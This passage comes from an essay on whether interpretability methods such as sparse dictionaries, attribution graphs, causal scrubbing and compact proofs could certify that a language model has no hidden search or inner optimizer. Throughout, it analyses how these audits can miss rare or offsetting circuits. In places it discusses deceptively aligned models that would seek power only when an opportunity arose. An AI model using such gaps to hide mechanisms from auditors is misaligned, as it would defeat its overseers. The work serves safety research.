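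Sensitivity, the share of a concept's occurrences that activate its feature, matters more for a claim of absence. If a feature labeled "comparing two options" responds to only half of the model's comparisons, an auditor who takes its inactivity to mean that the model is making no comparison will often be wrong. Anthropic tried to measure sensitivity by having Claude rate 160,000 snippets of text for four concepts. One concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, was too rare to produce enough examples. For the others, the features did not perfectly match the concepts researchers had assigned to them, and some evidence suggested that several features jointly represent a broad topic.

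Some of the variables in a search may have no counterpart in the text. For example, a program might keep track of the best score it has found so far, or how many options it has examined. Both quantities are simple and have a clear role, but they don't correspond to any topic or phrase. A feature for the best score so far might be active in passages about cooking, tax law and chess, and a person reading these passages would probably call it uninterpretable. The features most relevant to certifying absence could well be among the hardest to label from examples.

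### One network, many possible lists

A dictionary's entries also depend on its size. Engels and colleagues cite work by Bussmann and colleagues, who found that larger dictionaries add both features that smaller ones lacked and finer versions of existing ones. For example, a "dog" feature might become several features for different breeds. These finer versions make the list longer but not more complete.

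Taken far enough, this could hide how a network works. For example, a network might represent colored shapes using three features for color and three for shape. A dictionary with nine entries could store "red circle", "blue square" and every other combination. It would reconstruct the activations with fewer active entries at a time, but it would obscure that the network handles color and shape separately. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one entry for every input it was trained on, which would make it complete on those inputs but useless for understanding the network.

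Some features may not be single directions. *Circuits Updates* discusses representations in which related values lie along a continuous curve, so that midnight on Tuesday might sit between Tuesday and Wednesday. Every point on the curve could count as its own feature, which would make the list infinite, or the whole curve could count as one. Olah argues that most interpretability work could adapt to this with little change. But in a certificate, "every feature" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies what counts as one feature.

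Researchers haven't settled on a definition of a feature either. Elhage and colleagues considered three and mostly treated a feature as a property to which a large enough network would dedicate a neuron. This is hard to check in the network being studied. *Interpretability Dreams* also warns that a plausible feature can be illusory. An image classifier may have detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in one layer and a detector for dog heads in the next. A probe on the earlier layer can find a "dog head" direction by combining the parts, even though that layer has no dog head detector.

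### How much of the computation the features explain

A list of features doesn't show which features cause which. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with the kind of replacement model that revealed rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The replacement model keeps the network's attention heads but replaces its neurons with features, each of which reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and every later one. An attribution graph then shows how strongly each active feature affects other features and the output on a single prompt.

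The replacement still matches the original only roughly. The largest replacement for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The average error in reconstructing the neurons' outputs was 11.5% for this replacement and 21.7% for Haiku's largest replacement, which had 30 million features.

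To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the replacement gets wrong as error terms, and they hold the attention patterns at the values they had in the original. The corrected version then produces exactly the same output, because they built it to. They caution that it may still use different mechanisms. They also measured how much of each graph comes from features and how much from error terms:

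| Features used in the replacement | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Each contributes to all later layers | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Each contributes to one layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness score, which gives partial credit, measures what share of the inputs to the important parts of the graph comes from features or the prompt rather than error terms. The replacement score is stricter and measures what share of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt through features. A replacement score of 0.61 means that the other 39% of the influence starts at error terms, which can't be traced further because they have no inputs in the graph.

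Even these graphs are too large to read, so researchers prune them. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while the default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. Pruning is reasonable for finding the main mechanism behind an answer, but an auditor who wants to show that no mechanism of a certain kind exists can't discard the weaker paths without arguing separately that they don't matter.

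The same problem affects other small explanations. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, developed a method to estimate which part of a given size best approximates the full model's output. They found that a small part, mostly from early layers, can reproduce the most likely tokens in the model's output distribution. An explanation can therefore account for a model's most likely outputs while leaving out much of the network.

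Attribution graphs have been useful enough that researchers at several organizations, including Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and Goodfire, worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend them, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research. But while the graphs show what information attention heads move between positions in the text, they don't show why the heads move it. This omission matters especially for finding a search process. If a model selected among options by attending to the best one, the comparison would take place in the step that the graph holds fixed.

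An inventory of features can also leave out repeated computation. On a prompt asking for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, a version with separate features for each layer showed a chain of features that reinforced one another, including ones for Copenhagen and Denmark. The version whose features write to many layers collapsed this chain into a single early step. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also has features reinforcing one another in this way, their graph misrepresents it. If a language model compared options from layer to layer, much as the Sokoban network does from pass to pass, a tool that merges repeated steps could show the chosen option without the comparison that led to it.

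Each graph explains only one prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read the connections between features directly from the weights. Because millions of features share the same space, nearly all of them appear connected, including pairs that are never active together in ordinary text. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together filters out most of these meaningless connections, but it would also filter out a real circuit that is active only in situations missing from the data.

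### A complete list could still miss a search

Even if better methods solved all of these problems and gave an auditor every feature of a network, correctly labeled, the auditor still might not know whether the network searches. Search is a process, and the same features can take part in very different processes.

Two maze networks could both have features for "the left route is open", "the right route is open", "the left route is shorter" and "go left". In one network, the route features compete, and the winner activates "go left". The other network recognizes the maze and activates "go left" from memory, while its route features only help it to describe the maze when asked. The networks have identical feature lists but differ in how those features are connected. Two layers with 12 million features each can have up to 144 trillion connections between them.

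The process may also have no feature that represents it. A chess program that searches a tree of moves chooses a move based on thousands of small evaluations, and the reason for its choice may not be stored anywhere in the program. Similarly, a network could work toward an objective without having a feature that means "my objective". Such a network might fall outside the 2019 definition of an inner optimizer and still be dangerous for the same reasons.

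*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay critical of the field, objects to enumerative safety mainly on the grounds that the danger of individual features is a poor guide to the danger of the whole system. It compares features to atoms, which can be harmless individually but make up something dangerous. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that can only recognize guns. The essay argues that the dangerous properties are high-level abilities, such as hacking or situational awareness, which depend on many harmless features. A model that knows the date, its location and what its users need has some of the ingredients of situational awareness, but removing that knowledge would make it less useful.

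Elhage and colleagues partly anticipated this by making their claim about circuits. According to the essay, stating the proposal in terms of circuits doesn't fix its problem. That seems too strong as a general claim about circuits, since features and the weights between them did reveal the competition between routes in the Sokoban player. But that network is tiny, and part of it remains unexplained.

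The essay also quotes Hubinger on a harder case, in which a deceptively aligned model is not planning its deception during the inspection, just as a factory robot need not be planning what it would do in a jungle. If a model would start looking for a way to seize power only when an opportunity arose, an inventory built from ordinary text might contain few signs that it would do so.

### Two alternatives to listing features

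Researchers at Apollo Research and Goodfire have worked on decomposing a network's parameters instead of its activations. They aim to split the parameters into components that add up to the original network, with only a few needed for any one input. Each component would ideally be a mechanism, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know about than a feature is. If the components do add up to the whole network, every mechanism must be somewhere among them.

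That would help with completeness, but a search could be included in the sum without being visible. The method learns from sample inputs which components it can keep separate. If a search never runs on those inputs, nothing pushes the method to give it its own component, and its parameters could be scattered across others. The auditor would still have to work out what each component does and how they interact.

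The other alternative is to look for a channel through which any deliberate reasoning has to pass. An auditor who found one could monitor it and ignore most of the network. Written reasoning is an obvious candidate for long searches, but a model can reason without writing the reasoning down, as the models that wrote only dots did. Reasoning might also bypass a channel inside the network. Experiments can show that a model often reasons through such a channel, or that blocking it disrupts reasoning on some tasks, but a certificate requires showing that no search can take another route.

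### Whether complete understanding is worth pursuing

An incomplete inventory can't prove that a model contains no harmful mechanism, because one could be in the part it omits. One answer is to run the model without that part. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model and ran only that, a mechanism in the remaining 0.1% would have no effect.

The certificate would then apply to the replacement and not to the original. The replacement would also have to be good enough to use, and matching on half of a set of difficult tokens is far from enough. The understood part would need checking too. A feature can carry information in the exact strength of its activation, or do something its label omits, and many features that each make sense could combine into something nobody expected.

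People who still hope for complete understanding mostly argue that the obstacles are technical. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy models by penalizing activations during training, though this raised the loss. They think it should be possible to build large models without superposition, and are mainly unsure whether such models could perform competitively. *Interpretability Dreams* suggests that even billions of features might be manageable, because features often come in families, such as detectors for the same curve at different angles. The connections between them follow the same pattern, so researchers might be able to understand a whole family at once. Olah also considers having AI systems label the features, but worries about relying on one model to audit the safety of another.

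Amodei is more optimistic about the timescale. He would bet strongly that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years of 2025, and he says Anthropic's goal is to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But he compares the result to an MRI scan, a checkup with a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems. That goal is weaker than establishing a claim about every feature, and it calls for positive controls rather than a complete inventory.

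## Ablation tests and the fraction of loss explained

Any inventory of features leaves something out, so an auditor needs to know how much the missing part matters. The usual test is to ablate everything the inventory omits and measure how much the loss rises.

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, introduced the most systematic version of this test. The method, also called causal scrubbing, gives a whole explanation a single score. A score close to 100% looks like good evidence that the explanation leaves out nothing important, including any search the model performs.

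### How causal scrubbing works

An explanation like "this head finds dead ends" is too informal to test automatically. Causal scrubbing requires a researcher to turn it into three things:

1. **The model's graph.** Each node is a piece of the network's computation, such as an attention head, and the edges show which nodes feed into which. The graph must give the same output as the network on every input in the dataset.
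2. **The interpretation graph.** Its nodes are quantities that a person can understand, such as "the left route is open".
3. **The correspondence.** This matches each node of the interpretation with a node of the model. If part of the model has no match, the hypothesis claims that it doesn't matter for the behavior.

The correspondence specifies which activation carries a quantity but not how the activation encodes it, which is still enough for a strong prediction. If the only relevant information in an activation is whether the left route is open, the researcher should be able to replace it with the activation from any other maze where the left route is open. If a part of the network doesn't matter at all, its activation could come from any maze.

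The algorithm makes all of these replacements in the same run. It starts at the output with a reference input and works backward. For each matched node that feeds into the current one, it picks a random input that has the same value as the current input under that node's interpretation, then repeats the procedure from that node with the new input. Unmatched nodes that feed into the same node all take their activations from one random input. The network ends up combining activations from many inputs, which need to agree only on the features that are relevant under the hypothesis. The researcher then compares the average loss with that of the original network.

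Many earlier tests set activations to zero or to their average instead. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, argue that this can give misleading results. They imagine a network that normally relies on two parts but has learned to use a third if the second switches off. Zeroing the second part activates the backup, so performance hardly changes and the second part looks useless. Replacing its activation with one from a different input doesn't activate the backup, so performance falls. An auditor who zeroed a search circuit could likewise wrongly conclude that it was useless if the network had a heuristic as a backup.

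### An example by hand

We can adapt a small example from Chan and colleagues. A network receives three whole numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7. It should answer "yes" if the first or second number is greater than 3. Part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part C does something with the third, and part D combines the results. Suppose the hypothesis describes A, B and D correctly and claims that C doesn't matter.

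Take the reference input (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "yes".

1. D should carry "the first or second number is greater than 3", which is true here. The algorithm picks another input for which it is true, say (7, 0, 4).
2. For (7, 0, 4), A should carry "the first number is greater than 3", which is also true. The algorithm picks (4, 1, 2), so A sees a 4.
3. For (7, 0, 4), B should carry "the second number is greater than 3", which is false. The algorithm picks (1, 2, 5), so B sees a 2.
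4. C takes its activation from a random input, say (0, 3, 1).

D receives a "yes" from A and a "no" from B, so it outputs "yes", which is still right even though none of the original numbers are left in the calculation. Because the hypothesis is correct, the output stays right for every reference input and every choice of replacements.

Now suppose the researcher overlooks B and claims that only A matters. B then receives a number from a random input. If the reference input's first number is greater than 3, the network still correctly answers "yes". Otherwise, the right answer depends on the second number, but the network uses a random one and is wrong half the time. It therefore gets 25% of all answers wrong, compared with none before.

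### From loss to a percentage

To put such results on a common scale, Chan and colleagues define

loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − randomized loss) / (model loss − randomized loss) × 100%

The randomized loss is the network's loss after the researcher shuffles the correct answers among the inputs. In the example, we can use the share of wrong answers as the loss. The right answer is "yes" for 75% of inputs, so after shuffling the network is wrong 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time. The correct hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, and the one that omits B recovers (25 − 37.5) / (0 − 37.5), or 33%.

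Chan and colleagues warn that this percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction, because it can be negative or exceed 100%. They treat it as an aid for comparing losses.

In one experiment, they studied a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. Earlier work suggested that two attention heads carry the result of one check, whether there are as many opening as closing parentheses, while a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The researchers tested this hypothesis and then refined it:

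| What the test assumes | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unaltered network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two heads compare the counts and a third checks the order | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The first two heads also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, with details of how the heads get their information | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

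Adding detail lowered the score because a more specific hypothesis allows more replacements, and each replacement is another chance for the hypothesis to be wrong. The score of 88% was also little evidence that the first hypothesis had left out the check on the first parenthesis. The researchers already suspected this omission from other evidence.

The choice of baseline makes all of these scores look better than they are. About 26% of the strings are balanced. A program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57, which counts as 87% of loss recovered. A reader who saw only that score would probably not guess that such a program could achieve it. The most detailed explanation scores lower. This comparison is a little unfair, since the scrubbed network is as confident as the original and log loss penalizes confident mistakes severely. The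 detailed explanation is more accurate than the constant guess, at 82% compared with 74%.

The other experiment studied induction heads, which help a language model continue repeated text. If "Dursley" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Durs", an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. In the standard account, a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head uses these marks to find the "ley" that followed "Durs". *Causal Scrubbing* tested this account in a two-layer model with only attention heads and reports that it recovered just 35% of the loss.

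The induction head has three inputs, which determine what it looks for, what it matches against and what it copies. Tested separately, the claims about these inputs recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the loss. An explanation can therefore be much worse than its parts suggest. The researchers raised the overall figure to 86% by letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one and adding several other paths.

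This 86% is not comparable to the 88% for parentheses. Here, 0% is the loss of 0.213 when the induction heads receive a different text, compared with 0.160 for the unaltered model. The percentage is therefore a share of a 0.053 gap, measured on tokens chosen because induction often helps predict them. It measures how well the researchers explained what these heads contribute, and gives almost no information about the rest of the model.

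A score can also depend on parts of the network that nobody has explained. Variengien applied causal scrubbing to a published circuit for choosing between two names, the same task He et al. used to compare copies of GPT-2. The original work had not studied the network's neuron layers, so one test left all of them intact along the circuit's paths. This is a fair test of which attention heads matter, but a certificate that relied on it would have to assume that no search takes place in the neuron layers.

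### Wrong explanations that pass

Causal scrubbing catches many errors. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tried it on small programs they had written themselves, so they knew the correct explanation. One program added four digits in a certain order. The researchers tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses, and the loss was higher for orders that got more steps wrong.

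But false explanations can also get perfect scores. Suppose a program adds up a list of numbers and then mistakenly adds 2, so its error is always 2. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores this number, so causal scrubbing replaces it at random. Half the time, the replacement is the same and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time, 1 becomes −1, which cancels the mistake and reduces the error to 0. In the remaining quarter, −1 becomes 1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

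This can only happen when the original model makes mistakes, because scrubbing cannot improve on a perfect answer. No model can predict text perfectly, so we can't rule this out for language models.

Parts of a network can also offset each other. *Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a heuristic that works only in some situations, together with a circuit that suppresses it. Where the heuristic works, the suppression only does harm, so an explanation that ignores the suppression overstates how much the heuristic contributes. This can hide the omission of other parts. Suppose a heuristic adds 3 to the log odds of the right answer, a suppressing circuit subtracts 1 and a search adds 1. The total is 3, the same as for the heuristic alone, so an explanation that includes only the heuristic could reproduce the network's output and still miss both the search and the suppression.

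Similarly, if an explanation of the chess network Leela left out both the network's look-ahead and its late shift toward safer moves, it might still predict the final move quite well.

Some hypotheses pass because they are too vague to rule out a search. Suppose a researcher matches the middle layers of a maze network to a single node, "the shortest open route". Causal scrubbing would only check whether these layers produce equivalent results for mazes with the same shortest route. The hypothesis would pass whether the layers compared routes or retrieved a memorized answer. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that "an interpretation is only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

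Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, replied that the test can distinguish two sorting algorithms if the hypothesis represents each step of one algorithm as a separate node. An auditor could likewise write out, step by step, how a network recalls a route without searching. But this requires the kind of detailed hypothesis that lowered the parenthesis checker's score. Chan and colleagues also let researchers rewrite the model's graph in any form that gives the same outputs, a freedom they call one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach.

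Causal scrubbing is also limited by the dataset. If two quantities always go together in the data, the test allows the same replacements for both, so it can't show which one the network uses. For example, if every door in the data is red and nothing else is, the test can't distinguish a search for doors from a search for red things.

### Attempts to make the score harder to fool

The simplest fix is to compare losses on each example before averaging. In the program that adds 2, half the examples would then show a change of 2, and the false hypothesis would fail. Comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* also suggest comparing the outputs of the original and scrubbed networks, without using the correct answers.

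Shlegeris objects that this would also penalize an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise. Someone who wants to know why a model performs well has no reason to explain the noise. But an auditor looking for hidden mechanisms can't assume that unexplained variation is noise. Direct comparison seems better for a claim of absence, even if it makes good explanations look worse. It still wouldn't detect parts that offset each other within a single example.

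A stronger repair looks for the worst result the hypothesis allows. Causal scrubbing normally makes as many replacements as it can and chooses them at random. An adversary could instead choose the permitted replacements that do the most damage, or make the hypothesis more specific in whichever way changes the result most. *Causal Scrubbing* suggests that this would force an explanation to include every mechanism that matters, because the adversary could expose any omission.

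That is close to what a certificate needs, but the adversary has to find the missing mechanism. If it finds nothing, the auditor still has to judge whether it would have found a missing mechanism that existed. Shlegeris also regrets presenting causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses. He now prefers to say that it computes a strong prediction made by a hypothesis, which researchers can compare with what the network does. A failed prediction counts against the hypothesis, but a successful one may also follow from other hypotheses.

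*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines tests that score how well a circuit reproduces a full model's behavior. It finds that the scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices, such as whether researchers ablate whole components or only the connections between them, and what they substitute for the original activations. It concludes that a score reflects the researchers' methods as well as the circuit. Anyone issuing a certificate based on such a score would therefore have to fix these choices in advance, or an auditor could try several and report the most favorable score. The certificate would also need to include confidence intervals, since every score is estimated from a limited number of interventions.

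### Rare searches and constant ones

Since the loss is an average, even a near-perfect score can hide a rare circuit. Suppose a circuit acts on a fraction p of tokens and omitting it raises the loss on each of them by Δ. If the gap between the randomized loss and the model's loss is G, an explanation that is otherwise perfect recovers

1 − pΔ / G

of the loss. Take a circuit that acts on one token in a million and changes the loss there by 10 nats, the unit of loss for natural logarithms. This is a huge effect, equivalent to dividing the probability of the right token by about 22,000. With a gap of 4 nats, the missing share is 0.000001 × 10 / 4, or 0.00025%. The explanation recovers 99.99975% of the loss without the circuit.

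No existing explanation of a language model comes anywhere near this level, but even if one did, the circuit could still matter. A service that generates a billion tokens a day would run it about a thousand times a day. The test inputs would also be unlikely to trigger it. The parenthesis experiments used 2,000 scrubbed inputs. With one token to predict in each, there would be a 99.8% chance that the circuit acts in none of them.

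If the circuit never acts on the test data, perhaps because it responds only to a rare opportunity, omitting it does not change the loss. More data from the same source would not help, so researchers have also tried to estimate rare behavior from a network's structure rather than waiting for it to occur.

The argument is much weaker for a search that the network uses often. Suppose a search helps with one token in ten and lowers the loss on each of those by half a nat. An explanation that left it out would raise the average loss by 0.05 nats, so it could recover at most 98.75% of a 4-nat gap. If a detailed explanation without any search recovered 99.9%, we would have good reason to think that the network contains no search of this size. For example, an explanation of the Sokoban player that ignored its path channels would get a visibly poor score, because the network relies on them constantly.

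An ablation test could miss a search circuit if a heuristic finds the same answers, because the search would then add nothing to performance. Replacing activations with those from other inputs partly solves this problem. If the search circuit is treated as irrelevant under the hypothesis, causal scrubbing gives it a different input, and it then promotes an answer to a different problem. This should raise the loss even if the heuristic is right. If the activations were set to zero instead, the circuit would promote no answer, and the heuristic would still supply the right one.

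A high score can therefore support a limited certificate that, on text like the test data, any search the explanation omits makes a net contribution of less than a stated amount to the average loss. The certificate limits only the net contribution, so individual parts could still have large effects that offset each other. The explanation would also have to be specific enough to rule out a search in the parts it includes.

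Scores are currently too low for us to conclude much from this. An explanation that recovers 90% of a 4-nat gap leaves 0.4 nats unexplained, which could come from eight searches like the one that helps with every tenth token.

### What a small loss gap is worth in compute

A few percent of unexplained loss can represent a large difference in ability. Most of the reduction in loss comes early in training, when a language model learns common words and basic grammar. Further improvements require more and more computing power, so two models of very different ability can have similar losses.

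*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) converts the loss a dictionary adds into an equivalent reduction in training compute. The OpenAI team trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations, replaced the activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstructions, and measured how much the loss rose. With the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The method applies to any model if its developer knows how loss falls with compute.

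To relate this to loss recovered, suppose that the gap is again 4 nats and that ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.25 nats. The 0.25 figure is only illustrative, and the real value depends on the model.

| Loss recovered | Unexplained loss | How often a 10-nat circuit could act unnoticed | Compute for an ordinary model with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.004 nats | 1 token in 2,500 | 96% of the original |
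| 99% | 0.04 nats | 1 token in 250 | 69% |
| 95% | 0.2 nats | 1 token in 50 | 16% |
| 90% | 0.4 nats | 1 token in 25 | 2.5% |

On these assumptions, an explanation that matched a model with a tenth of the compute would still recover about 94% of the loss.

Slightly inaccurate reconstructions could raise the loss by making every prediction a little worse without removing any particular ability, so the conversion doesn't mean that nine-tenths of GPT-4's abilities were missing from the dictionary. But losing a few advanced abilities completely could cause the same rise, and the average loss doesn't show which happened. This is a serious problem if we are looking for search, because several of the studies of rhyming found clear signs of planning only in larger models. Planning could be among the abilities that a large model has and one trained with a tenth of the compute lacks.

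Shlegeris later wrote that his biggest regret about causal scrubbing was thinking he knew how to interpret its numbers. He thought a score of 95% would have suggested a basically correct explanation, but the team's much lower scores could mean anything from "good enough" to "basically useless". In a later review, he said the results had led Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months afterward, and he doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Another commenter agreed that the metric was reasonable but thought he was underrating its influence on later work.

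He suggested judging an explanation by whether it helps with a practical task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail or telling apart two mechanisms the model might be using. The second task is close to what an auditor needs. Researchers could try it on the Sokoban player by writing one explanation that includes the competition between routes and another that leaves it out. If the two got similar scores, a high score for an explanation of a language model would be little reason to believe that the model doesn't search.

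## Proofs about small networks and limits set by architecture

A causal scrubbing score averages over randomly chosen replacements, so an explanation can score well even if some permitted replacement would break it. A proof has to hold for every permitted replacement, including the worst. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers, using their understanding of the networks to shorten the proofs.

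### A network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer with a single attention head and no neurons. On average, the networks are correct on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to into the output. For the input (12, 40, 41, 7), about 77% of the attention goes to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40, so the network answers 41.

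Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The brute-force program runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. It finds the exact accuracy, but each additional number in the input would multiply the computation required by at least 64.

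A shorter strategy relies on the network's structure, which consists of one attention head and a direct path from the last number to the output. Gross and colleagues prove that if such a network answers certain simple inputs correctly, it also answers inputs that mix them correctly. To cover (50, 12, 7, 30), for example, the program checks inputs like (50, 12, 12, 30) and (50, 7, 7, 30), which have the same largest and last numbers. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of possible values, so they call this the cubic proof.

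The sub-cubic proofs also use what the researchers learned about the head. The head attends so little to numbers far below the largest that the program can group these numbers together and use the worst case for the whole group.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% | 16,000 |
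| Best sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column estimates how many free parameters someone would still need to describe the network's behavior, assuming the proof is right about its structure.

The team compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Some sub-cubic variants that used less of the researchers' understanding guaranteed an accuracy of only slightly above zero. Among certain proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for networks that matched the interpretation more closely.

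Gross and colleagues describe a proof as an ablation that sets every unexplained part to its most damaging values. This resembles the adversary that Chan and colleagues proposed for causal scrubbing, but a proof has the advantage that it can bound the damage from the worst replacement without finding it.

### Small errors that add up

These proofs are also hard to extend to larger networks because they must cover the worst case. An interpretation always leaves small errors that look like noise. In practice, these errors mostly cancel out, but a proof can't rely on that without an argument for why they cancel.

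For example, suppose 10,000 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.01. If their signs are random, the size of the total is usually around 1, but the proof has to allow for all the signs matching, which would make it 100. In a deep network, later layers can also amplify the errors of earlier ones. If each of 50 layers could at most double an error, the bound would grow by a factor of about a quadrillion, even if no real input caused similar growth.

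Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a single layer. When they replaced each of the matrices that determine attention with a simple approximation, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof worthless. Multiplying the matrices out would have prevented this, but they were trying to avoid that work. They speculate that there is often no short explanation for why noise doesn't build up across layers, and suggest settling for heuristic arguments about the typical case instead of proofs about the worst case.

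*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem for statistical tests. Suppose the explanation of each component is wrong on at most 2% of inputs. With 50 components, these errors could in principle affect every input, so the separate tests would guarantee nothing about the whole explanation. Palumbo and colleagues therefore also test increasingly long chains of components together.

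Researchers have made some progress on neurons, which the 2024 networks lacked. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier work had checked what its 512 neurons do by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like a narrow rectangle under a curve, and that together the neurons approximate the area under the curve. This let them bound the error for all inputs with a number of operations proportional to the number of parameters. The bound is "non-vacuous" only in the sense that the proved error is smaller than the quantity the neurons compute.

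### Proofs about circuits and replacement models

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for a simplified version of a network, called a circuit, that provably agrees with the original. The circuit's output must stay within a set tolerance of the full network's for every input in a stated region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. To prove this, they connect both to the same input and use existing verification software to bound the difference between their outputs.

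The experiments compared the provable method with the usual approach of checking agreement on sample inputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the usual approach took 0.2 seconds per circuit, but only 46.5% of its circuits agreed with the network across the whole region. On three other image datasets, between 9.5% and 27.6% did. The provable method took about 50 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10, and all of its circuits agreed. They were only slightly larger, averaging 19 components instead of 16.

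A circuit that provably agrees with the network can still leave out much of what the network does. In a toy example from Hadad and colleagues with six components, the first produces the right answer by itself and the other five cancel out. A different pair of components also produces the right answer. Proving that one of these circuits matches the network would not show that the network relies on it, or that the remaining components do nothing.

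A stronger version of the guarantee holds for any values the excluded components could take in the region, so it limits how much those components can affect the output on the reference inputs. It still doesn't show which algorithm the included components carry out, and they could be running a search.

The image networks are small, and current verification software can't handle a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff (2026) therefore verify one layer at a time in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They construct a region around the activations for a sentence that also contains the activations for similar wordings. They then prove an upper limit on how far a replacement model can differ from the original layer anywhere in that region.

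The gap was large in every layer of GPT-2 and tended to be larger in later ones. The researchers also found actual points in the regions where the two differed a lot, so loose proofs were not the only reason for the gap. They then trained a replacement for one layer to keep the provable gap small, which cut the certified bound by about 90%.

This helped much less with the features that an auditor would read. Of the 20 most active features for a sentence, only two or three provably remained among the most active throughout the region. Ladner and Althoff attribute this largely to GPT-2's own sensitivity to small changes in its input. A replacement that closely matches the model will have the same sensitivity.

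The proofs for separate layers don't yet combine into one for the whole model. To combine them, the region at each layer would have to contain everything the previous layer could produce. At the layer Ladner and Althoff studied most closely, the region would need to be about five times as large. They also point out that a faithful replacement can be incomplete if it has too few features to represent something unsafe.

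| Work | What the researchers proved | What a claim of absence would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | A minimum accuracy over all inputs | A proof about how the network gets its answers |
| Yip and colleagues | A maximum error for one layer of neurons | The same for deep networks, and a proof that excludes search |
| Hadad and colleagues | Agreement between a circuit and a small network in a region | A proof that neither the circuit nor the rest searches |
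| Ladner and Althoff | A maximum gap between one layer and its replacement in a region | Proofs that cover all layers and every relevant feature |

None of these results proves that an algorithm is absent. The tightest bound for the network that finds the largest number comes from brute force, which reveals nothing about how the network works, because a lookup table with the same answers would get the same bound.

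### Whether a bound on behavior would be enough

If we could prove that a network does nothing harmful on any input, it would matter much less whether it contains an inner optimizer. We can already do this for the network that finds the largest number, because we can check all 16.8 million of its inputs. We therefore don't need to know whether it searches.

For a language model, such a proof would have to cover far more inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-token texts. A bound on average accuracy also would not rule out rare failures. Even the cubic proof's bound of 95.31% would allow wrong answers on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. A useful bound would have to hold for every input, or at least for every input that could lead to serious harm.

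We would also need a formal definition of harm. The approach of Gross and colleagues works for any score we can specify precisely, such as "outputs the largest number". "Does not give harmful advice" is harder to specify, partly because the harm may depend on what people do with the advice.

When a task has a precise specification, checking a network's outputs may be easier than showing that it has no inner optimizer. For example, a short program can reject any invalid path through a maze. This guarantees that only valid paths get through, regardless of how the network found them. A bound that covered enough of the network's behavior would therefore make it unnecessary to show that an inner optimizer is absent, but such bounds seem easiest to get for tasks where an inner optimizer was not much of a concern.

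### How many steps fit into one forward pass

A language model's forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can't carry out a search that needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow. This limit applies to every possible mechanism, including ones nobody has thought of.

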